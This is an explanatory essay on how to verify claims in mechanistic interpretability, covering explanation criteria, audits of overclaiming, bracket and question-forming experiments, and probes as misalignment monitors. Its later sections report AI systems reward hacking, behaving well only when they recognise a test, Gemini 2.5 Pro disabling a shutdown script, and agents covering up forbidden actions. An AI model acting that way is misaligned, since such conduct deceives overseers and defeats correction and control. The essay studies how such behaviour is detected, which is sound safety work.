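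No experiment on this layer could favour one description, because each can be translated into the other. Whether the network "really" adds x and y first is then a question of which coordinates to use, and the answer may depend on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that any invertible linear transformation of the features is acceptable if the goal is only to classify inputs, but that editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying individual features.

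The three circuits in the max network don't all meet the condition. Removing either neuron alone leaves the output unchanged, which only the circuit with both neurons predicts. Lookup-table maps fail differently. They agree with the algorithm on the names used to train them but give unreliable predictions for new ones.

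## Criteria for a verifiable claim about model internals

If several explanations can fit the same network, researchers need to say what an explanation must achieve before they accept it. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi have proposed conditions for calling an explanation mechanistic. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state exactly what they measured and claim no more. A modest claim about a correlation can meet Joshi and colleagues' standard without qualifying as a mechanistic explanation.

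### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation of a neural network as mechanistic only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Each explanation in the right-hand column fails one of these conditions. The pen and cube examples are their own, and they adapted the seasons example from the physicist David Deutsch.

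| Condition | What it requires | An explanation that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It concerns the network, not the software around it | The chatbot got the sum right because it had access to a calculator |
| Ontic | The things it mentions exist, as far as anyone knows | The aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen off the desk |
| Causal-mechanistic | It gives a chain of causes without gaps | The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms |
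| Falsifiable | Some observation could count against it | The seasons change when Zeus feels like it |

The pen and cube examples show that an explanation can meet one condition and fail another. The explanation of the pen gives a complete chain of causes, but it relies on the aether, a substance that physicists once thought filled space and that does not exist. Tungsten atoms do exist, but the explanation of the cube's weight leaves out how they produce it.

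The ontic condition is the hardest to check, because there is no direct test of whether a "feature" is real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue, much as Salmon did about molecules, that it would be a remarkable coincidence for an explanation to be badly wrong if it predicts the activations at every layer and those activations meet Harding's conditions for representing something. The argument is weaker for networks than for molecules, because Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps made nearly perfect predictions on familiar names even for networks that had never learned the task.

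A claim can meet the falsifiability condition without being causal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi imagine someone who predicts, with 85% confidence, that ice cream sales will be above average on any day with a reported shark attack. Someone could check this against a seaside town's records without assuming that shark attacks affect ice cream sales. Likewise, recordings alone could refute the claim that h2 matches the toy network's output in 90% of training cases. That claim is about the network and mentions a real neuron, so it fails only the causal-mechanistic condition.

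Ayonrinde and Jaburi intend their definition to distinguish one kind of research, not to rank it above others. They think reading a model's written reasoning, which fails the model-level condition, is plausibly useful in practice, as are methods that describe a network through human concepts without tracing causes. They would just rather not use the term they define for either approach.

An explanation can meet all four conditions without being good. A complete list of every number a network computes on some input meets them, but nobody would learn much from reading it. Sun and Toneva make a similar point about circuits, noting that under their definition every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself.

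### Matching the steps as well as the outputs

An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the steps to match. They define an explanation as faithful in this sense to the degree that its values for each layer are close to the network's activations at that layer, over a chosen set of inputs.

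The definition excludes many explanations that only get the outputs right, but it isn't strict enough as written. Take the network in which h1 and h4 both copy x and the output is the larger of the two. Suppose someone says that h1 and h4 copy x and that the output then copies h1. This gives the right value for every neuron and every output on every possible input. It is still wrong about h4, as an ablation would show:

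| Run | Output according to the explanation | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 1, with h1 set to 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say elsewhere in the paper that the causal structure has to match at each stage. This stronger criterion is the one to use, and testing it requires interventions.

### Ranking the explanations that qualify

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from an awkward case. Two research groups studied the same algorithmic task and produced explanations of the same model that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. To choose in such cases, the paper collects a dozen "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. It considers three the most important:

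- Simplicity, which researchers can measure by counting the things an explanation mentions, by its length in bits, or by the length of the shortest program that produces it.
- Fruitfulness, which is success in predicting data that nobody had when the explanation was written.
- Being hard to vary, which means that any small change makes the explanation worse.

The Greek myth of Demeter and Persephone is falsifiable but easy to vary. It predicts that winter comes everywhere at the same time each year, which Australia's seasons refute. But a storyteller could replace the gods with different ones and keep every prediction. The modern explanation relies on the tilt of the Earth's axis, which can't be replaced without changing the predictions.

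Formally, an explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit increases

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k(E) is its complexity. Consider 100 typical runs of the toy network and the explanation "the output matches h2 with probability 0.9". In bits, the first term is 90 log₂ 0.9 + 10 log₂ 0.1, or about −47. If we edit the explanation to "the output matches h1 with probability 1", the first term rises to 0 and the explanation gets no longer. The h2 version is therefore easy to vary. But if x1 and x2 had agreed on every run, both explanations could have claimed probability 1 and would have tied. This criterion can only be as discriminating as the data.

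*Evaluating Explanations* also rates existing methods. Sparse autoencoders do poorly on the hard-to-vary criterion, because some of their features could be changed with little effect on the network's performance. Circuits do better on causation, but researchers usually study them one at a time and say little about what they have in common.

The paper's strongest endorsement is of compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guarantee about the network's accuracy. Suppose we add 20 more inputs to the toy network and connect them to nothing. Without an explanation, proving that the output always equals x1 would require running all 2^22 input combinations, about 4 million. Someone who knew that only x1 matters could check that the other paths have zero weight and then run two cases. A better explanation gives a tighter guarantee with less computation. When the paper appeared in 2025, nobody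 knew how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

Explanatory virtues such as simplicity can also fail to favor one explanation over another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which a symmetry of the model maps one of two minimal explanations to the other, so no preference that respects the symmetry can distinguish them. The same problem arises with the two copies of x, because "the output copies h1" and "the output copies h4" are equally simple and equally accurate on ordinary runs.

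Researchers who study circuits have a criterion that rejects both, called completeness. Let F be the output when x = 1 and only certain neurons are active. For a circuit C in a network M, completeness requires

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

to be small for every group K of the circuit's neurons. If C contains only h1 and we remove h1 from both, the circuit outputs 0 but the network still outputs 1, because h4 is on. The circuit with both neurons passes. It also satisfies minimality, which requires each neuron to make a difference in at least one such test: once h4 is gone, removing h1 changes the output from 1 to 0. In larger networks, completeness and minimality can conflict with each other and with faithfulness.

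### Stating what a study measures

In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the estimand (the exact quantity that would answer their question), the set of interventions that their claim covers, and the equivalence class (all the hypotheses that the evidence cannot tell apart).

Their main example is a chatbot's refusals. Suppose a signal z in one layer is either 0 or 1, and the chatbot refuses half of 1,000 test prompts. The results in this table are invented, but the last two columns follow Joshi and colleagues.

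| Level | Result | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | The chatbot refuses 95% of the prompts on which z is 1 | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents refusal here, or computes it here |
| Intervention | With z set to 1 on every prompt, the chatbot refuses 80% | Intervening here changes refusals under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new kinds of jailbreak |
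| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak had worked, z was 0, and the chatbot refuses when someone reruns the prompt with z set to 1 | This change would have produced a refusal on that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The 95% and the 80% measure different things, so neither is a better estimate than the other. The 95% would be useful for predicting refusals, and the 80% for causing them.

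The equivalence class shrinks from one level to the next. After the first result, z might still do nothing, with some earlier signal both setting z and causing refusals. The second result rules that out but leaves open what z responds to and whether other mechanisms can also produce a refusal. Researchers don't always need to settle such questions. According to Joshi and colleagues, someone who wants to steer a model may only need to find the right group of directions.

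### How often claims go beyond the evidence

In a pilot audit, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. They rated both the wording and the methods from 1 to 3. Probing counted as association (1), activation patching as intervention (2), and tests of uniqueness as counterfactual (3). For wording, "predicts" was 1, "causally affects" was 2, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" were 3. A claim had a gap if its wording scored higher than its method.

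| Gap | Claims | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 46.5% | The wording matches the method |
| One level | 76 | 41.1% | Patching, described as finding "the circuit" |
| Two levels | 23 | 12.4% | Probing, described as showing what a model "encodes" |

One claim had no method to score. Of the other 185, 99 had a gap (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 63%). Gaps were as common in the body of a paper as in its abstract, so a shortage of space doesn't explain them. They were most common in work on circuits and least common in applied work.

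A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the original scoring under human supervision. Joshi and colleagues then had seven models, including Opus 4.5 again, score every claim from fixed instructions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.66 for methods but only 0.56 for wording, below the threshold of 0.6 they had set in advance. For just under half of the claims, all seven models agreed on whether there was a gap. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model, and Opus 4.5 found a gap in 42% the second time. The models' ratings of their own confidence barely agreed, with an alpha of 0.11. Of the 43 claims checked against the original papers, 84% needed no correction.

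The scale is also inconsistent. The scoring rules put "encodes" at the highest level, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer other researchers uses "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. The rules also treat "the circuit" as a counterfactual claim, although the paper explains elsewhere that uniqueness is a question of identifiability rather than level. Some authors surely write "the circuit" to mean "the circuit we found". When Joshi and colleagues excused 12 claims that rested on such conventions, the share of claims with a gap fell to 47%.

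It is fair to say that readers could take about half of the claims too strongly, but the exact percentage means little. Joshi and colleagues also warn against citing the percentage as evidence that the findings are unreliable. For example, one of the papers with a gap described an algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, and several groups have since replicated the paper's results.

A separate audit, Lin and Liu's *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), supports the same conclusion but has a different weakness. Lin and Liu looked for a section stating the assumptions under which an experiment supports a causal claim, such as the assumption that a patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. They found no such section in any of ten papers. Two human coders found none in another sample of 30, but they read only abstracts and basic details,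 so they were very unlikely to find one. The coders also judged that 19 to 26 of the 30 papers, depending on which of two methods was used to settle their disagreements, offered a score, such as the size of a patching effect, without arguing why it supports the causal claim.

### From a useful signal to a mechanism

Both audits compare finished claims with evidence. Hu and colleagues are more concerned with what researchers should find out next. They begin with the warning that every result depends partly on how someone measured it, then distinguish five questions:

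1. Is this the right thing to study? The explanation may lie in single neurons, groups of neurons or whole circuits.
2. Does the network use the information, or is it merely present?
3. What does the component do with it?
4. How do the components depend on one another?
5. What stays the same when the inputs, the training run or the size of the model changes?

Hu and colleagues don't regard the list as a checklist to complete in order, because the answer to the fifth question may lead researchers to revisit the first.

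For the second question, *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes a control in which researchers fit another probe to shuffled labels and push activations along its direction. Suppose that pushing along the original probe's direction changes the refusal rate by 30 percentage points. If pushing along the control direction changes it by 28 points, almost none of the original effect has to do with the concept, so the effect doesn't support the claim that the network uses the concept. The paper adds that researchers shouldn't count a success as evidence if they reached it by trying methods until one worked.

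An intervention can show that a neuron affects a model's output without showing what the neuron responds to. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and must choose between the masculine "el" and the feminine "la". One neuron determines whether it writes "el". In the training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron may therefore respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which would not. To find out, researchers need sentences about women who are doctors and men who are not.

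Neuroscientists have faced the third question as well. Temporarily silencing a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the bird recovers its song. The sudden silencing also disturbs areas further along, so it disrupts singing more than the region's own contribution would explain.

Research on mice illustrates the fourth question. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced one side, and its predictive activity soon returned. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Either side can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which experiments on one side alone could not have established.

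On the fifth question, Hu and colleagues cite evidence that individual features vary between separately trained autoencoders, although the autoencoders cover much the same subspaces. They also cite language models in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant while the components carrying it out changed. These findings suggest that the ontic condition may be easier to meet for a subspace or an algorithm than for one named feature.

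### Four kinds of result compared

The table applies these criteria to four invented findings about a chatbot. All four concern the model itself, so they all meet the model-level condition.

| | Probe result | Feature label | Steering effect | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | A probe predicts refusals with 95% accuracy | The label "abusive request" predicts when a feature is active | Adding a direction raises refusals from 5% to 80% | Twenty attention heads reproduce the refusals when the other heads are ablated |
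| Estimand | Accuracy on held-out prompts | Match between label and activity | Change in the refusal rate | Difference between the circuit's outputs and the model's |
| Level | Association | Association | Intervention | Intervention |
| Ontic? | The direction exists, but it may not be a unit of the model | The same, and another autoencoder may not find it | The direction exists, but the model may never use it | The heads exist, but their supposed roles may not |
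| Causal-mechanistic? | No | No | One link in a chain | Yes, if researchers also explain each step |
| What would refute it? | Low accuracy on similar prompts | Abusive requests that leave the feature inactive | No change when someone repeats the experiment | Different answers on similar prompts |
| What can't it tell apart? | Refusal and anything that accompanies it | Abuse and anything that accompanies it | The model's usual route to refusal and an artificial one | This circuit and others that work equally well |
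| Claim that goes too far | The model computes refusal here | The model uses this feature to detect abuse | This is the model's refusal direction | This is the refusal mechanism |

Every finding in the table is falsifiable, including the two that involve no intervention. The claims in the last row could also be true, but each needs a further experiment. Researchers would have to change the activations to test the claim about the probe, and look for alternatives and remove heads in combination to test the claim about the circuit.

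### Whether the criteria are too strict

One might object that almost no claim in the field would meet these criteria. Lee and colleagues come close to this objection when they argue that many causal interpretations aren't properly falsifiable, because changing one feature affects several behaviours, the same change works on some inputs but not on similar ones, and different features seem to control the same behaviour.

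These are serious problems, but I don't think they all concern falsifiability. A prediction that a feature will increase refusals on every harmful prompt is falsifiable, and it is false if the feature does so on only half of them. Calling the prediction unfalsifiable is fairer when nobody said in advance which prompts counted.

*A Mathematical Philosophy* cites a result as explanatorily faithful: an account of how a small network learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The paper acknowledges that other explanations do worse, since performance drops noticeably when researchers substitute them for part of the network's computation. It also suggests that the statistical tests in common use may be too weak to establish explanatory faithfulness.

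So the objection is right about complete explanations of large models. It has less force against partial results, which can still supply a link in a longer chain, and hardly any against the standard set by Joshi and colleagues. They cite as exemplary a paper on probes for monitoring AI systems in production. The paper reports where the probes work and where they fail to generalise, and makes no claim about what the model computes. It fully meets their standard, though its findings aren't causal-mechanistic.

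Lin and Liu respond to the related complaint that it is too early to demand formal statements of assumptions. They ask researchers to state only the assumptions that an experiment already depends on, and they exempt anyone who doesn't make a causal claim. They worry, though, that researchers might paste the same paragraph into every paper.

### Precise enough for what?

Another objection is that no single standard could suit every purpose. *A Mathematical Philosophy* accepts much of this objection and quotes the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." Someone who has to guarantee a system's safety needs more precision than someone who wants to adjust its tone slightly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, crediting Nora Belrose, add that we must also choose how to measure precision. In the example with two copies of x, the claim "the output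 copies h1" has no error if we measure ordinary runs, but is completely wrong about the output if we ablate h1 when x is 1.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, go further and doubt that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to know, without deciding which level is the real one. If the same is true of networks, it may not be a problem that a larger autoencoder splits one feature into several. This view conflicts with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that there is a unique ideal explanation for researchers to uncover. The two equally good descriptions of the one-step adder support Williams and colleagues' view.

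The purpose of a claim determines only which questions matter and how much error is acceptable. "The output copies h2" may be accurate enough to predict what the toy network will do, but the claim that setting h2 to zero will switch the output off is false whatever the purpose.

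## Prediction and monitoring without a causal basis

Barometers help people forecast storms without causing them, and h2 likewise predicts the toy network's output without causing it. But h2 predicts well only on the training distribution, and forecasts matter most when a network receives untested inputs. To make a strong case for correlational work, researchers therefore have to show that signals recorded on familiar data can predict behaviour on new data, whether or not those signals cause it.

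In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) set out to predict how a network would handle new inputs, much as engineers specify the conditions under which an instrument may fail. Researchers usually test an interpretation by predicting what an intervention will do.

### Two rules for brackets

They trained small networks to label strings of brackets true or false. Two rules fitted the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point when the string is read from left to right.

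| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Training data |
| `()))` | False | False | Training data |
| `())(` | True | False | New data only |

Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a network could label all of them correctly with either rule. The 1,000 new strings all had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, in an order that broke the nesting rule. A network that labels these strings true is counting, and one that labels them false is behaving as the nesting rule requires.

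The researchers trained 270 transformers with one to three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. They also varied the random starting weights, the order of the data and the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but the networks differed greatly on the new ones:

- 66 networks labelled every new string true, exactly as the counting rule requires.
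- 28 networks labelled at least 90% of the new strings false, close to the nesting rule, though only three did so every time.
- 18 one-layer networks went by the first bracket and answered true if it was an opening one. They can't have used this shortcut on familiar strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong.

Most of the others were in between. Accuracy on familiar strings barely reflected these differences, so Li and colleagues looked at the attention heads. Each network gives its answer at a marker at the end of the string, and the researchers measured each head's attention from that marker to each bracket. They looked for heads that separated "violations", the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones in the string up to that point, from all other positions. In `())(`, only the third position is a violation. They classed a head as hierarchical if it did this in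 at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

Nearly all the hierarchical heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads always attended more to violations. Sign-matching heads did so only when the last position was a violation, and otherwise attended more to positions that were not violations.

None of the one-layer networks had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on familiar strings labelled most of the new strings as false. Only 68% of the networks that mostly followed the nesting rule had such a head, so the forecast missed the others.

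Li and colleagues also tested forecasts on networks they had set aside. Each score below is the probability that a randomly chosen network from the nesting group ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Forecast uses | Networks set aside at random | Networks with an unfamiliar combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
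| Five simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who knows how a network was trained and has seen similar networks can make a better forecast without looking inside it. Attention becomes useful when the training settings are unfamiliar. The second test had to leave out one-layer networks, which are easy to classify, and this probably accounts for part of attention's drop in the last column.

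### Removing the patterns

The researchers then tested whether the deeper networks relied on these attention patterns by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over the string, without changing anything else. This made networks with violation-detecting heads worse at the nesting rule, as expected if the heads helped to apply it, but made networks with sign-matching heads better at it. The presence of sign-matching heads therefore predicted the nesting rule even though the heads suppressed it. Ablating heads one at a time gave the same result, as did replacing each attention pattern with its average.

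However, this finding depends on how the researchers sorted the heads. They sorted them by behaviour on familiar strings for the forecasts, but by behaviour on the new strings for the main ablation result. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings favoured violations on the new ones. When the researchers sorted heads by familiar strings instead, ablation tended to make networks with either type of head worse at the nesting rule. So the pattern that suppresses the rule correlates with it, but differs somewhat from the pattern used for the forecasts.

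Ablating the heads lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but changed accuracy on new strings substantially. Across networks, the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24, which may be partly because accuracy on familiar strings changed too little to vary much. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for the damage on familiar strings, as in self-repair, but become unreliable on new ones. Whatever the reason, an experimenter who ablated the heads on familiar strings and saw no effect could easily have concluded that the heads didn't matter.

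### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues' second task gives cleaner evidence of prediction without causation. They studied 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. A model gets "The dog will chase the cats that can swim" right whether it moves the first helping verb or the main clause's helping verb to the front, because "will" is both. The two rules produce different questions from "The dog that can swim will sleep". Moving the first helping verb gives "Can the dog that swim will sleep?", while moving the main clause's helping verb gives "Will the dog that can swim sleep?"

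All the models were perfect on familiar sentences and differed almost only in their random seeds. The researchers looked in the first three layers for a head that paid more than 20% of its attention to the main helping verb in at least 80% of familiar sentences, and found one in 59 models. The published success rates imply that about 45 of those 59 (76%) mostly followed the main-verb rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 models without such a head.

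Ablating these heads changed the models' use of the main-verb rule by less than one percentage point on average and did not change accuracy on familiar sentences. The researchers sorted the heads by familiar data throughout, so the same heads that predicted the rule had no measurable effect on it. They may still have had an effect that other heads made up for.

Li and colleagues call the conflict between prediction and ablation in the bracket networks a proof that such cases exist, and they don't present their experiments as a general result. Both tasks were artificial, with two known rules to choose between, and the researchers could train or obtain many comparable networks. In larger models, a single head may matter less, and it is harder to decide what to look for because people often don't know in advance which rules a model might have learned.

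Li and colleagues describe their aim as instrumentalist, since the hierarchical pattern only has to help predict what a network does. They defend this approach by comparing it with other sciences. Geneticists, for example, have used correlations to link red hair with how people respond to painkillers. Interventions in genetics can also mislead researchers. Editing a cell's genes can activate p53, a tumour suppressor, so researchers may unintentionally select cells in which p53 is defective.

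### Correlations within one network and across many

In the bracket experiment, Li and colleagues measured a correlation across many networks, with each network counted as one data point. The correlation between h2 and the toy network's output is instead measured across many inputs to a single network.

| | Within one network | Across many networks |
|---|---|---|
| One observation | One input | One trained network |
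| Example | h2 is on when the output is 1 | Networks with a hierarchical head follow the nesting rule |
| Likely confounder | Something in the inputs | Something in the training |
| Most likely to fail | On a new kind of input | On networks trained in a new way |

Either kind of correlation can exist without the other. Suppose x1 and x2 are equal on every training input, so a network can learn to copy either one. Of 100 trained networks, 50 copy x1 and 50 copy x2. A spare neuron, k, which is always on and connects to nothing, appears in 45 of the networks that copy x1 and in 5 of those that copy x2.

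A network with k has a 45/50 = 90% chance of copying x1, so k helps predict what the network will do when x1 and x2 disagree. But k is constant within any one network, so it can't correlate with that network's output. Removing k would also have no effect. The prediction works because something in training tends to produce both k and a reliance on x1.

Li and colleagues similarly suggest that sign-matching heads may be side effects of learning the nesting rule. This kind of correlation can hold after a change of inputs that would break one like h2's, because researchers have already compared the networks' internal patterns with their behaviour on the new inputs. But that comparison requires many networks, so a company with one large model and no similar ones can't establish such a correlation.

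### Predicting one model's mistakes

Within a single model, the evidence favours causal signals. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer a question correctly. They used five tasks, including checking whether a price fell within a range, completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, and recalling facts. They changed details that should not affect the right answer, such as the currency sign, the language of the names or the wording of the prompt.

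They fitted ordinary probes to predict whether answers were right or wrong, using activations from three places. The first was the part that earlier interventions had matched to a variable in an algorithm for the task, and the second was everything outside that part. The third was the last token of the prompt, which researchers often use when they don't know which activations matter.

They also tried counterfactual simulation, which checks whether the model still computes the variable correctly. In the Mary and John task, for example, the variable is whether the answer is the first name or the second. To test the model on a new prompt, they patch this signal from the new prompt into several old prompts that the model gets right. If the new prompt's answer is its second name, the patched model should give the second name in each old prompt. The more often it does, the more likely the model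 is to answer the new prompt correctly.

The table gives results for one change to each task. Each score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Task and change | Probe outside the causal variable | Probe at the last token | Probe on the causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, different currency sign | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
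| Names, different language | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, with a distraction added | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, reworded | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

At the last token, the average score of ordinary probes fell from 0.88 on familiar inputs to 0.71 across the ten input changes tested. Probes on the causal variable fell from 0.90 to 0.78. Counterfactual simulation beat every other method on eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods.

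Causal signals were not always better predictors. In the last two tasks in the table, a probe on the causal variable did no better than one at the last token, probably because the two locations were the same or nearly the same. When the researchers reworded the names task, the probe on the causal variable scored only 0.67, compared with 0.75 for the probe outside it. Some signals in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted mistakes poorly, perhaps because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

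Counterfactual simulation's high scores also come partly from using a known algorithm for the task and several extra runs of the model for each prediction, not just from its choice of activations. When the known algorithm is very incomplete, as it is for multiple-choice questions on many subjects, the method has only a small advantage over the model's own confidence.

These results are compatible with the bracket experiment. Within a single model, a non-causal signal predicts mistakes only while the inputs keep it correlated with whatever causes the mistakes, and changing the inputs can break that correlation. Li and colleagues' forecasts depended instead on how training had shaped each network, and they were weaker when the training settings were unfamiliar.

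### Probes as monitors

Companies use probes to monitor models for signs of misbehaviour. Such a probe has to catch a large enough share of bad cases without flagging too many harmless ones. Neither rate depends on whether the signal it reads contributes to the misbehaviour.

A causal signal can be worse for monitoring than a non-causal one. Suppose ten different mechanisms can lead an AI agent to cheat on its tasks, each responsible for a tenth of the cases. A neuron that controls one of these mechanisms is a cause of cheating, but a monitor that reads only this neuron will miss 90% of cases. A monitor that reads a signal accompanying all ten mechanisms could catch most cases, even if that signal causes none of them.

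Probes also take little compute to run. The model has already computed its activations, so a linear probe adds only one weighted sum and a cutoff. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring system. The later layers are a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, after which people respond. If later layers check what a probe flags, a fair number of false alarms is acceptable, but cases the probe misses may never reach those layers.

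Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. The company built probes that use this signal to detect reward hacking as it happens. The signal can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't cause the behaviour. The word "know" in the title suggests that the model represents its own cheating, but a probe's accuracy alone can't establish that.

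A monitor does need a signal that stays reliable on the data it will be used on. Huang and colleagues' results show how quickly an ordinary probe can deteriorate, even when the changes look trivial. Researchers at Google DeepMind had hoped that probes built on sparse autoencoder features would hold up better, because a classifier that uses a few understandable features seems less likely to pick up accidental patterns. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that this prediction was mostly wrong.

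A monitor can also pass its tests because the tests are too easy. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on a model that deceives people strategically. Knowing that the detector's signal has a causal effect would not fix this, because the signal could cause the admissions. Developers need test cases in which a model lies without admitting it.

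### Pragmatic interpretability

In a December 2025 essay, Nanda and colleagues explained why their team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They were disappointed by progress toward it, including their own. One obstacle, they thought, was that self-repair made it hard to get clean information from causal interventions. They wanted instead to work on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and to measure their progress with "proxy tasks", practical tests that stand in for a goal nobody can test directly yet.

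Their own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024, had persuaded them that they needed such tests. They had often judged an autoencoder by how accurately and sparsely it reconstructed activations, but they couldn't tell from better scores what anyone could do with the features. They learned much more from trying to use autoencoders. The results were poor when they tried to build robust probes or remove knowledge from a model, and better when they tried to discover unexpected things inside models.

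In the essay's main example, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0% in Anthropic's alignment tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. A team led by Jack Lindsey found a direction associated with this recognition by comparing a single pair of prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Nobody had a full explanation of how the model recognised tests, and autoencoder features worked no better than this simple direction.

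The example shows that pragmatic interpretability need not be correlational. Subtracting a direction is an intervention, so the 8% is a causal result, although the researchers obtained it without identifying a mechanism. Nanda and colleagues prefer whatever simple method works, which may be a probe, steering or a method that doesn't use the model's internals.

In another project, they investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say clearly that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This is good causal evidence about the effect of the instructions, and they obtained it without examining the model's activations.

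Some researchers object that this approach discourages fundamental science. Newton could hardly have justified his work on mechanics by naming a practical test that it would improve within ten years. Nanda and colleagues leave room for curiosity-driven work but advise researchers to limit how long they explore before looking for a test of their findings. They also admit that Lindsey's team has succeeded with a looser approach, using objective tasks mostly for validation at the end.

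### From an alarm to a cause

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change of direction in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now puts more effort into work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The two main applications are monitoring models for misalignment that they don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

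The case for monitoring activations is stronger now that models' written reasoning is less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As more of a model's reasoning happens only in its activations, people who read its text will miss more, and even an imperfect probe may be useful.

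Root causes matter because AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. After such an incident, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and which parts of its situation led to its decision.

Monitoring and finding root causes need different evidence. Suppose a probe flags 95% of the runs in which an agent covers up a mistake. Engineers can use the probe to stop these runs even if the signal it detects doesn't cause the cover-ups. But if they retrain the model to remove that signal, they may lose the warning without changing the behaviour. To find the cause, they would have to change the activations or the agent's situation and see whether the cover-ups stop. The probe can still help them choose which runs, and which moments within a run, to examine first.

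### Whether success on a proxy carries over

Joshi and colleagues accept that interpretability can be judged partly by its uses, and they describe causal inference as a complement to the pragmatic approach. But they worry that researchers can't tell from success on a proxy task when the same method will work elsewhere. For example, ablating a circuit may suppress a behaviour on the test set, but the circuit may be brittle on different inputs. They therefore argue that researchers should state which assumptions would make a result hold in a new setting, as well as the estimand and the rival explanations that still fit the evidence.

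Suppose we want to detect abusive requests, represented by x1 in the toy network, and our test set contains only inputs on which x1 and x2 agree. A detector that reads h1 and one that reads h2 will both score 100%, and further testing on such inputs can't reveal that only the first still works when x1 and x2 disagree.

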